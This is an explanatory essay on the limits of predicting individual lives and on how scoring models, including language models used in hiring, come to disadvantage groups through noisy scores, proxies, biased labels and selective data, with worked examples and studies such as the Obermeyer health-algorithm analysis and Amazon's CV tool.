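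These results are based on 2,121 families and predictions six years ahead. The researchers are keeping the other half of the data for a final check. A welfare agency's model may train on far more people and predict only weeks or months ahead, both of which should help. But the agency usually has fewer facts about each person, and it has to apply old patterns to a later period, when they may no longer hold. The automated procedure came close to the winning entries on the five outcomes it shared with the Challenge, so the procedure itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

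### Millions of records or one good question

A competition in the Netherlands tested prediction with data on far more people. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. All worked with a survey, and some also had access to government registers. The registers covered about 6 million people, with decades of detail on income, work, education, housing and family ties. The survey had only 1,382 people with known outcomes, but its questions covered whether and when they intended to have a child.

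The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who did have a child) with recall (the share of actual parents whom the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best model using the registers scored 0.59, with a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%. Out of 1,000 residents, about 150 had a child. The model would predict a child for about 175 people, of whom 96 had one and 79 did not. It would miss the other 54 people who had a child.

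The best survey model had an F1 score of 0.76. Part of its lead comes from the sample, because 22% of the survey group had a child, compared with 15% in the registers, and F1 tends to rise when an outcome is more common. After the organisers adjusted for this difference, the survey model scored 0.63, with a margin of error that included 0.59. A fairer comparison tested both models on the same survey respondents, and the survey model had the smaller squared error. Its advantage was modest, but it was trained on fewer than 1,000 known outcomes, compared with about 4 million for the register model.

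The survey's strength was its question about whether people intended to have children. Registers record a person's salary, address and siblings' children, but not whether the person wants a baby. A model that used the answer to that question alone scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey entries did better. When the organisers removed the answer from two of the strong models, performance fell substantially, and the hundreds of other survey questions did not make up for the loss.

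More records would not have closed the gap, because the register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 training cases. But adding its predictions to the survey model raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available.

Asking people more questions helps an organisation score them only if they answer honestly. The Dutch respondents gained nothing by hiding their plans, but a job applicant who intends to leave within a year has a good reason to say otherwise.

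### Do newer models do better?

Several recent projects treat a life as a kind of text. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, a model that processes Danish records of health, education, work, income and addresses as a sequence of events, much as a language model processes words. It predicted outcomes from early death to details of personality, and it beat earlier models "by a wide margin". But a model can beat its predecessors and still be wrong about most individuals. In the Dutch competition, a version of life2vec and a large language model trained on written-out life histories each scored 0.57, just below the 0.59 of a more conventional method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

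In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) started with a language model with 24 billion weights that had already learned from ordinary text how schooling, jobs and illnesses tend to go together. They trained it further on the life histories of about 52,000 Germans, then tested it on 13,000 others. The model used each person's history up to a random point to predict the next event and the age at which it happened. It got both right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional model. It correctly predicted death as the next event in 29.8% of cases, compared with 10.3%.

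Liu and colleagues call the first result a threefold improvement, although 35.3 is about 2.4 times 15.0. Most of the gain was in timing. The two models were close on the type of event alone, at 61.6% and 58.2%. Some events are also nearly automatic. The end of military service follows its start, and the researchers added a retirement at 67 to the record of anyone without an earlier one. LifeSentence is still an advance, and its results suggest that older methods left some information unused. But it gives no reliable measure of its own uncertainty, which anyone using it to make a decision about an individual would need. It also reproduces the lower earnings of women and mothers, and its developers cannot tell how much of that pattern comes from the German data and how much from stereotypes in the text it was first trained on.

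The best evidence for prediction from a person's own writing comes from essays written in 1969, when British researchers asked eleven-year-olds, all born in the same week of 1958, to write about their imagined lives at 25. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education…*, used a language model to turn those essays, about 250 words each, into numbers for a prediction model. The essays predicted the children's cognitive ability with an R² of 0.57, nearly as well as their teachers' ratings did (0.62). Combining the essays with the ratings and genetic data raised the R² to 0.70.

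However, the children already had this cognitive ability when they wrote the essays, which sampled it directly. Predicting how far they would get in education by age 33 was harder. Predictions based on the essays scored 0.26, and those based on all three sources scored 0.38, which cuts the typical error by about 21%. For motivation at school, predictions based on the essays scored only 0.08. An employer who reads a cover letter for signs of commitment is trying to judge something closer to motivation than to vocabulary.

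#### Does a low score prove that lives are unpredictable?

Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that a poor score doesn't prove that an outcome is unpredictable. Every score depends on the facts the model had, how well they were measured, and the method. Since nobody knows what data or methods will exist later, nobody can tell how much of today's error is permanent. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) similarly argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that anyone who wants to infer from the Challenge that the outcomes are unpredictable must first rule out other explanations, such as too few families or missing facts.

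The argument is sound, and Wolfram's essays show that an unusual source can contain a lot of information. But the argument is about what may become possible, and an agency buying a scoring system today has to use today's records. The Dutch study also rules out some of the alternatives for one outcome, where neither a shortage of people nor of methods explains most of the error.

### Where the error comes from

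Sara McLanahan, who co-organised the Challenge, thought that either luck mattered a great deal in people's lives or social scientists' theories left out important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). A team that included two of the other organisers then interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024). The team deliberately chose many families whose children had much better or worse grades than the winning model predicted.

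They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = variation among people with identical records + squared error in estimating those people's average

Children who gave exactly the same answers to every question in the study would still have different grades at 15. The best a model can do is predict their average grade. The spread around that average is the first part of the prediction error, which Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error. The second part, learning error, arises because the model has to estimate the average from limited data and gets it somewhat wrong.

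#### Later events

One girl, whom the researchers call Bella, had a happy childhood with two working parents. After the last interview used for prediction, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. For a boy called Charles, the change was much smaller. He attended an online school and for one term did his schoolwork in the basement, where he played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15, and he got 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother stopped him from working there.

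No one could have recorded either event at age nine. In the births study, Sivak and colleagues tried to estimate how much such chance matters. They simulated a population in which everyone's age, partnership and wishes were known and everyone acted on those wishes. The only uncertainty left was how soon a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted, and whether contraception failed. Even then, the best possible F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. The real model's F1 was 0.76, well below that range. Some of the difference must come from missing information, and some from chance events the simulation left out, such as losing a job or meeting a partner.

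#### Facts nobody recorded

Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, and an elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school each morning. Her grandparents helped her get into a better school. The study had no record of the help from her neighbour and grandparents. Lola's grade average was predicted to be 3.04, but it was 3.75.

Other facts were recorded, but in too little detail. At age nine, Hennessey had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The model treated her like every other child who had chosen that answer and predicted an average of 2.71. Her actual average was 1.25.

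Stories like these can mislead, because it is easy to find a cause for a bad grade once you know about the grade. The researchers reduced this risk by having someone who did not know the child's results lead each interview. Still, other children lose a parent and keep their grades, and the interviews can't show how often this happens. The interviews also did not produce a short list of missing questions that would have fixed the predictions. One child had a helpful neighbour, and another had a landlord who built a gym in the basement. No questionnaire can cover everything like this.

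"Irreducible" is therefore narrower here than it sounds. Someone could have asked about Lola's neighbour, so that part of the error is irreducible only for a model restricted to the existing answers. This removes much of the apparent disagreement with Yan and Rahal, who treat as truly random only what would remain if researchers measured everything perfectly. They also count errors in recording the outcome, which relate to the problem of wrong labels in the next section.

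#### Too few similar people

Adding facts about people also makes it harder to find two who match. If each of the Challenge's 12,942 variables were a yes or no, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. No child in the data has an exact match, so a model has to generalise from children who are similar in some ways and different in others.

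Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, there would still be 500,500 weights to estimate from 2,121 children. Data on more children would improve the estimates but would not reduce the variation among children with identical records. Adding variables would reduce that variation, but it would also make the weights harder to estimate. A developer who wants to reduce both kinds of error therefore needs more variables and more cases, and for many decisions about people there are not enough past cases.

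### Useful for a group, weak for one person

A weak score can still be useful. In an invented example, a score splits 2,000 tenants into two halves. In the high-risk half, 20% will fall behind on the rent, compared with 10% in the other half. The overall rate is 15%, so predicting 15% for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. Predicting each half's own rate reduces the error by 0.05² = 0.0025, which makes R² about 0.02, lower than the median in the study of 484 outcomes.

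A charity with 1,000 grants to give out would reach about 150 of the tenants in trouble if it chose at random. If it gave them to tenants in the high-risk half, it would reach 200, a third more for the same money. A tenant who gets a grant without needing it isn't harmed.

A landlord who used the same score to turn away the high-risk half would refuse 800 people who would have paid. The best guess for anyone in that half is still that they will pay, since four out of five do. Better statistics about the group would not change this. Lundberg and colleagues note that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members differ widely. With records on a million tenants, the landlord could be almost certain that 20% of the group would not pay and still know no more about which applicants those would be.

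The landlord could ask for more detail about each applicant. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) explains that this may reduce the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, but not the uncertainty that comes from chance. It may not even reduce the first kind, because fewer past tenants fit a more detailed description, so their average is harder to estimate. Like anyone who rejects applicants, the landlord would rarely learn of his mistakes.

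## Why does a hard judgement push a model towards race, sex or age?

When the evidence about a person is weak, the average of that person's group can improve a guess about them. Economists call using such averages statistical discrimination. *The statistical theory of racism and sexism* (Phelps, 1972) proposed a model of this, which *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) corrected and extended. Both papers were about employers, but the arithmetic applies at least as well to machine learning, because training a model means reducing its average error.

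### A noisy score and a group average

Suppose an employer tests applicants. Each score x is the applicant's true ability q plus an error u, which covers lucky guesses, a bad night's sleep and questions that missed the point. The errors average zero and have nothing to do with ability. The reliability of the test, λ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability:

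λ = variance of q ÷ (variance of q + variance of u)

A test with a reliability of 1 has no error, and a test with a reliability of 0 is a lottery.

Someone with an unusually high score has probably had some luck, so the best guess of their ability lies between the score and the average, μ. Call the fraction of the distance to keep k, so that the estimate is μ + k(x − μ). A small k ignores real differences between people, and a large k lets in more of the test's error. With V for the variance of ability and N for the variance of the error, the expected squared error is:

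(1 − k)²V + k²N

This is smallest when (1 − k)V equals kN, which makes k equal to V ÷ (V + N), and that is λ. If groups have different averages, the estimate is most accurate with the average of the applicant's own group, μ_g:

estimate = λx + (1 − λ)μ_g

Suppose two applicants both score 60, one from group A, where average ability is 50, and one from group B, where it is 40. These numbers are invented, and a real gap might come from unequal schooling. The last two columns show the typical error across all applicants, assuming the groups are the same size and ability has a standard deviation of 10 points within each.

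| Reliability | Estimate, group A | Estimate, group B | Gap | Typical error using group averages | Typical error using one common average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59 | 58 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 56 | 52 | 4 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 53 | 46 | 7 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 42 | 9 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Knowing an applicant's group barely improves a prediction when the test is good, but removes 7–9% of the typical error when the test is poor. With a poor test, two applicants from different groups get very different predictions despite identical scores.

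A model trained on past applicants would learn these weights by itself. At a reliability of 0.3, the weighted sum with the smallest error is 35 + 0.3 × score, minus 7 for anyone in group B. Franglen had to type his penalties into the program at St George's, but this seven-point penalty results from correcting for error in the scores.

The reliability of most judgements about people is nearer the bottom of the table than the top. Reliability is the same quantity as the R² of a straight-line prediction of ability from the score within one group, and the best R² in the Fragile Families Challenge was about 0.2. At that level, two people with the same score get estimates of 52 and 44, a gap of eight points when their groups' averages differ by ten. *Why Racial Stereotyping Doesn't Just Go Away* points to honesty and work ethic, which employers say matter more than skills but are hard to observe.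 A model that judges motivation from cover letters has the same difficulty.

### Equally able people, unequal estimates

The employer's estimates in the example are correct on average. At a reliability of 0.3, the people in group B who score 60 do have an average ability of 46. But among people whose true ability is 60, test errors cancel out, so scores average 60 in both groups, while the employer's estimates average 53 in group A and 46 in group B. The same gap appears at every level of ability. An applicant from group B would need to score 83 to get an estimate of 53.

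Aigner and Cain called this inequality "profoundly disturbing", but they did not count it as economic discrimination, because each group's average pay would still match its average productivity. They argued that paying both applicants the same for the same score would discriminate against the group with the higher average. They attributed to Phelps the opposite definition, under which different pay for the same score is discrimination. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes this as the difference between assessing individuals and assessing groups. Discrimination law is closer to Phelps here, since deducting seven points for membership of a protected group is direct discrimination even if the deduction reflects an accurate group average.

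### A test that works less well for one group

Two groups with the same average ability can get different results if the test is less reliable for one of them. Suppose both average 50, and the reliability is 0.9 for group A and 0.3 for group B. A score of 70 then gives an estimated ability of 68 in group A and 56 in group B. Low scorers in group B benefit, because a score of 30 becomes 44 instead of 32, but this doesn't help them if the employer hires only people with the highest estimates.

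If the employer hires everyone with an estimate above 60, it hires about 15% of group A and about 3% of group B. In both groups, 16% actually have an ability above 60. Group B's hiring rate is 0.23 times group A's, far below the four-fifths threshold, although the groups are identical in ability and the employer has nothing against either. Aigner and Cain described the extreme case, in which a test is perfect for white applicants and useless for Black applicants. An employer who wanted above-average workers would then hire half of the white applicants and none of the Black ones.

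They thought this pattern was more realistic than the one Phelps had assumed, in which the test was more reliable for Black workers. Their evidence included a 1973 review which found that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used for American college admissions, predicted Black students' grades less reliably than white students'. A language model could create the same problem if it interprets some people's writing less accurately than others'.

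### Deleting the trait

Removing group membership from the data does not hide it from a model when other features contain the same information. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this removal "fairness through blindness" and the duplicated information "redundant encoding". They cite a study known as "Gaydar", which used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends on Facebook to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting his own answer from his profile would not have hidden it.

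Each feature can be a weak clue on its own. Suppose a form records hobbies, school type, email provider and similar facts, and each fact is true of 70% of group B and 30% of group A. Anyone guessing a person's group from one of these facts would be right 70% of the time. If the facts are independent of one another within each group, guessing by majority works much better:

| Number of facts | Correct guesses |
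|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 15 | 95% |
| 25 | 98% |

Each fact that matches multiplies the odds that an applicant is in group B by 7/3, and each mismatch divides them by 7/3. For an applicant who matches seven of nine facts, the odds are therefore (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If this applicant scores 60 on the test with a reliability of 0.3, the most accurate estimate is about 46, the same as when the form asked for the group. An applicant from group A who matches the same seven facts also gets 46.

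The model doesn't need a separate step to infer anyone's group. Suppose only one of the nine facts is in the data, a hobby with no bearing on ability. Because 70% of the people with the hobby belong to group B, their average ability is 43, while the average for everyone else is 47. If group membership were an input, the weight on the hobby would be zero. Without it, the weighted sum with the smallest error deducts about 2.6 points for the hobby. Yang and Dobbie, who study how algorithms disadvantage minorities even when race is excluded, distinguish such proxy effects from the direct effect of using race as an input.

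If the hobby is removed as well, the model may find another proxy. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue that denying an AI the obvious proxies "simply causes AIs to locate less intuitive proxies". They limit the claim to cases where no permitted data can capture a trait's predictive power more directly. This condition matters because, as the table of estimates shows, knowing a person's group adds almost nothing when there is a reliable measure of their ability.

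Outcomes would still be unequal even if a model had no information about people's group. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) models a lender whose scores are already the best available estimates, so learning an applicant's group would not improve them. Applicants who would repay are still less likely to get a loan if they belong to the group with the lower average score.

#### How much do real records reveal?

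The table of correct guesses exaggerates what happens in practice, because real features overlap. A postcode and a school often carry the same information, so the second adds little to the first. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* tested the theory on the health records of 7.7 million patients. Names and places of residence were useful but imperfect predictors of race, and the rest of the health record added little.

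This is good evidence that a large dataset does not necessarily reveal race. It is less reassuring for hiring, where most application forms include names and addresses. A model can also put a group at a disadvantage without identifying anyone's race with confidence. The penalty of 2.6 points came from a hobby, even though guessing a person's group from that hobby would be wrong 30% of the time.

### What ordinary writing gives away

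Text may reveal more about a person than a medical record does. For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users. They read the comments, recorded up to eight traits for each user, and rated how sure they were. Then they asked nine language models to guess the same traits from the comments alone. In their introductory example, a commuter complains about getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that turn.

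GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%), place of birth (92.7%) and relationship status (91.5%). Its accuracy was 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time. The eight traits did not include race or disability.

These figures cover only traits that a human reader could work out with reasonable confidence. The researchers could assign a sex to 311 of the 520 users, and were sure enough to test GPT-4 on 279 of them. GPT-4 matched their answer for about 273 users, just over half of the 520, and nobody knows how it would have done on the rest. The researchers also deliberately chose forums where people were likely to mention personal matters. A CV has fewer anecdotes but more dates and places.

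Removing explicit clues only partly stopped GPT-4 from inferring people's traits. The researchers used a commercial tool to replace names, places, organisations, dates and ages in the comments with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across traits, its accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on those that human readers had found easiest, because the tool had deleted the answer, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest, where the clues lay in regional phrases and context.

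In the same study, accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so they can probably infer at least as much. However, a model that can name a writer's sex when asked does not necessarily use it in other tasks, such as scoring a CV. Only an experiment on the scoring itself, such as a paired test, can show whether it does.

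### Cost in place of illness

So far, any difference between the group averages has been real, but a wrong label can create a difference in the data that does not exist in the target, or even reverse one that does. The best-documented case is a commercial program that American health systems used to decide which patients should get extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on the program's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health, a combination that outside researchers rarely get.

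The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so a health system has to choose whom to enrol. By industry estimates, software that helps make this choice is applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The software in the study calculated each patient's risk score from a year of insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% for enrolment. For other patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

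The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, comparing patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and hypertension among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores.

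The score was meant to reflect patients' need for care, but the model was trained to predict the total cost of their care in the following year. The score was nearly unbiased as a prediction of cost. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But the relationship between cost and illness differed between the two groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist appointments, and more emergency visits and dialysis.

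All these patients had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and childcare, and that doctors may treat Black patients differently or Black patients may trust doctors less. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those with a Black doctor accepted more preventive care. Whatever the causes, a program that predicted cost perfectly would still rank a Black patient below an equally ill white one.

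#### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, leaving out race and changing only the label each one predicted. They tested each model on patients it had not seen and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
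| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

These models differ modestly in general accuracy, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last.

The study is better known for its estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on how ill people turned out to be, which can't be known in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

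The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same features and training process but tried a label that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

Doctors had corrected very little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

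#### Better evidence does not repair a label

Better data about applicants can remove a gap caused by a noisy score, but not one caused by a wrong label. In the example of the two applicants, the gap shrinks as the test becomes more reliable and disappears at a reliability of 1. Suppose instead that both groups are equally able, but the label is a supervisor's rating, and supervisors rate everyone in group B ten points too low. A model that predicted the ratings perfectly would also score group B ten points lower on average. More data about each applicant would only help the model reproduce that gap.

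### Does the label measure what it should?

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms from algorithms come from skipping the checks social scientists use. They call the target a "construct", and the choice of a label is part of its "operationalization", the way someone turns an idea into numbers. The checks test reliability (whether a repeat measurement would give the same result) and construct validity (whether the number measures the right thing).

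The ratings of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, are an example of poor reliability. A model that judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

Validity is harder to establish, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. Three of them would have raised doubts about using cost as the label for health needs:

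- **Content validity** asks whether the measure covers the target and nothing else. Cost fails because it depends on access to care as well as on illness.
- **Discriminant validity** asks whether the measure varies with something it should not. Only 18% of the patients selected were Black, when racial gaps in health would lead one to expect more.
- **Predictive validity** asks whether the measure predicts related facts that went into neither the features nor the label. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs did not have the same health.

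The usual test in machine learning, accuracy on cases the model has not seen, is none of these. It compares the model's predictions with the same kind of label it was trained on, so the cost model passed. Comparing two systems can be just as misleading. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two risk scores may agree closely because both use arrests as the label for crime.

The checks matter even more for a prompted language model, because it may have no explicit label. If an employer asks a chatbot to rate "leadership potential" from 1 to 10, nobody has specified what the number should measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges.

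### Outcomes that nobody sees

Labels can be accurate for everyone in the data and still mislead, because some people are missing from the data. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, an employer learns whether people perform well only if it hires them, and a court learns whether people reoffend only if it releases them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

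Suppose half of the applicants in each of two groups would do well in a job. The recruiters are good at reading applications from group A, and 80 of the 100 people they hire from it succeed. They know little about the schools and employers that applicants in group B list, so they choose among these applicants almost at random, and 50 of the 100 they hire succeed. A model trained on the records of these hires would learn to mark down group B, although the only difference was in how well the recruiters chose.

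Dwork and colleagues describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a company picks random members of a group instead of qualified ones and so gives the whole group a bad track record. Once the model is in use, it selects fewer people from group B, which leaves fewer outcomes that could correct it.

Selection can also distort the data in the other direction. If recruiters had demanded more from women than from men, the women they hired would outperform the men, and a model might learn to favour women. Without outcomes for some of the rejected applicants, the employer cannot tell the size or direction of the distortion.

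### What the formula assumes

Aigner and Cain assumed that employers estimate group averages correctly. They reasoned that an employer with false beliefs would overpay some workers, underpay others and lose out to better-informed competitors. But they allowed that the mistake could last if all current and potential employers made it. This could realistically happen with software, because many organisations buy similar products. The Society of Actuaries judged all ten of the most widely used health risk programs by how well they predicted cost.

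A language model's associations with a group may not reflect measured averages, since they come partly from stereotypes in the training text. The formula gives the largest weight that accuracy could justify, but nothing stops a chatbot from giving the group more weight than that. Some economists distrust the theory of statistical discrimination for a similar reason. Quartz reports that William Spriggs, a former official at the US Department of Labor, saw it as an example of racism creeping into economics, since it explains bigoted beliefs as the result of observing differences between groups. Aigner and Cain themselves doubted that their models explained most discrimination in the labour market. The derivation shows that a model can penalise a group without prejudice, but it doesn't show that any particular system is free of prejudice.

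A proxy can also be relevant to the job, as the nursing qualification is. Comparing people within each group can separate a feature's relevance from its link to the group. In the hobby example, people in group B with the hobby were as able as those without it, so the hobby's whole weight came from its link to the group. A nursing qualification would predict performance among women and among men. Most real features are partly relevant to the job and partly a proxy for the group. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, says there is no obvious way to decide how much correlation with a protected trait is too much, or how much relevance is enough to excuse it. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, conclude that the legal meanings of "discrimination" and "fairness" will have to be re-examined.

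The formula is also designed to minimise the average error, but an employer can choose a different goal. At a reliability of 0.3, using a single average for everyone raises the typical error from 8.4 points to 9.0, and both applicants with a score of 60 get an estimate of about 50. A better test improves accuracy far more than group averages do. At a reliability of 0.6, the typical error with a single average is 6.6 points, well below the 8.4 points for the weaker test with group averages.

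## What have hiring systems been found to do?

CVs are weak evidence about a person, and Amazon ran into proxy bias with an early machine-learning tool for rating them.

### Amazon's CV tool

In 2014, a team at Amazon began writing software to review CVs and give each applicant one to five stars. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported the story for Reuters after speaking to five people familiar with the project. The models learned from CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018).

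By 2015, Amazon had realised that its hiring tool was not rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool's models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Goodman explains in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that they also marked down graduates of certain women's colleges, which presumably few Amazon engineers had attended.

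A shortage of women in the data doesn't by itself explain why Amazon's model penalised the word "women's". Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the employer hires a tenth of each. Penalising "women's" would not help a model predict who gets hired, because the employer hired women and men at the same rate. The penalty would appear if past recruiters had hired a smaller share of the women. It would also appear if the model scored CVs by their resemblance to those of existing staff, because a word that few engineers use would then lower an applicant's score. It is unclear from public accounts which of these happened at Amazon. Goodman describes a model that looks for resemblance, and argues that this makes copying the existing workforce "virtually guaranteed".

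Amazon edited the models to treat the terms related to women as neutral. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that Amazon still abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not ensure that the models would not learn other ways to discriminate. Reuters also reported that the models favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. A developer looking for bias probably wouldn't think to check these verbs, though they would check "women's".

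Amazon's recruiting tool was biased against women and also returned results "almost at random", according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a reprint of the Reuters story. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but Reuters's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone. Nobody has published a count of the women who lost an interview because of the tool.

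### Paired tests of language models

Most studies of language models in hiring are paired tests that change the name on a CV, and their results conflict. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found a strong preference for names associated with white people. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found higher scores for women and lower scores for Black men. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) found a preference for women in all 22 models tested. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that the preference for white names had disappeared or reversed in newer models.

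| Study | Models | Task | Result by race | Result by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 | Rank CVs by similarity to a job description | White names favoured in 85.1% of tests | Women's names favoured in 11.1% of tests |
| An and colleagues | 5 | Score one CV | Lower scores for Black men | Higher scores for women |
| Rozado | 22 | Choose between two CVs | Not tested | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
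| Gao and colleagues | 14 (13 for sex) | Say yes or no to a phone interview | From 2.1 points in favour of white names to 3.0 points in favour of Black names | From 1.9 points in favour of men to 5.8 points in favour of women |

These figures measure different things, and much of the conflict comes from that.

#### A share of tests is not the size of a gap

Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They put names on 554 real CVs from nine occupations and compared them with 571 job descriptions. The measure was cosine similarity:

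similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists of numbers. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers took the CVs most similar to each job description and tested whether each group's names appeared equally often in those CVs.

White names were favored by more than chance would explain in 85.1% of these tests, but that figure does not measure the size of the advantage. If a test selected 10,000 CVs, a split of 51% to 49% would be enough to count as favoring white names, and a hundred tests with that split would produce a figure of 100%. If a test selected only 160 CVs, the split would have to be about 58% to 42% to count.

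Even a slight effect could matter with these models, because their scores barely separated good matches from bad ones. On average, a CV from the right occupation scored only 0.0437 higher than one from a different occupation. Names also had more influence on shorter CVs, where they make up more of the text, and shortening the CVs raised the number of biased outcomes by up to 22.2%.

Some of the apparent racial preference may be a preference for common names. In one set of names, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the make-up of the US population. They found that matching names by frequency in a different way could change which race was preferred in most of the tests. The choice of names can therefore greatly affect comparisons between studies, since each uses its own set. It makes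 little difference to a Black applicant with a rare name, because the rarity itself works as a proxy for race.

#### Scoring one CV or choosing between two

Rozado gave each model a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. The models then saw the same pair with the names swapped. Across 70 professions and 30,690 valid answers, they chose the woman 56.9% of the time. But when they scored each CV on its own, from 1 to 10, women's average scores were only negligibly higher.

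Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose the scores it gives two CVs differ by an amount that follows a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of half a point. If a woman's name adds about 0.09 points to a CV's score, the woman's CV will be chosen over a man's in 56.9% of comparisons. An auditor who looked at average scores would hardly notice the difference.

The harm from a small preference depends on how an employer uses the model. If the employer sets a pass mark, the preference affects only applicants who score close to it. An and colleagues estimated that the score differences they found could change an applicant's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points at a given pass mark. If the employer instead asks the model to rank nearly equal applicants, a small preference can decide many more cases.

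When choosing between CVs, most of the models in Rozado's experiment also had a substantial tendency to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt. This does not create a false preference for women, because each sex came first equally often, but it can hide a real one. A model that always picked the first CV would choose the man once and the woman once from every swapped pair, and so appear fair. If an employer listed applicants alphabetically, such a model would favour people with surnames early in the alphabet.

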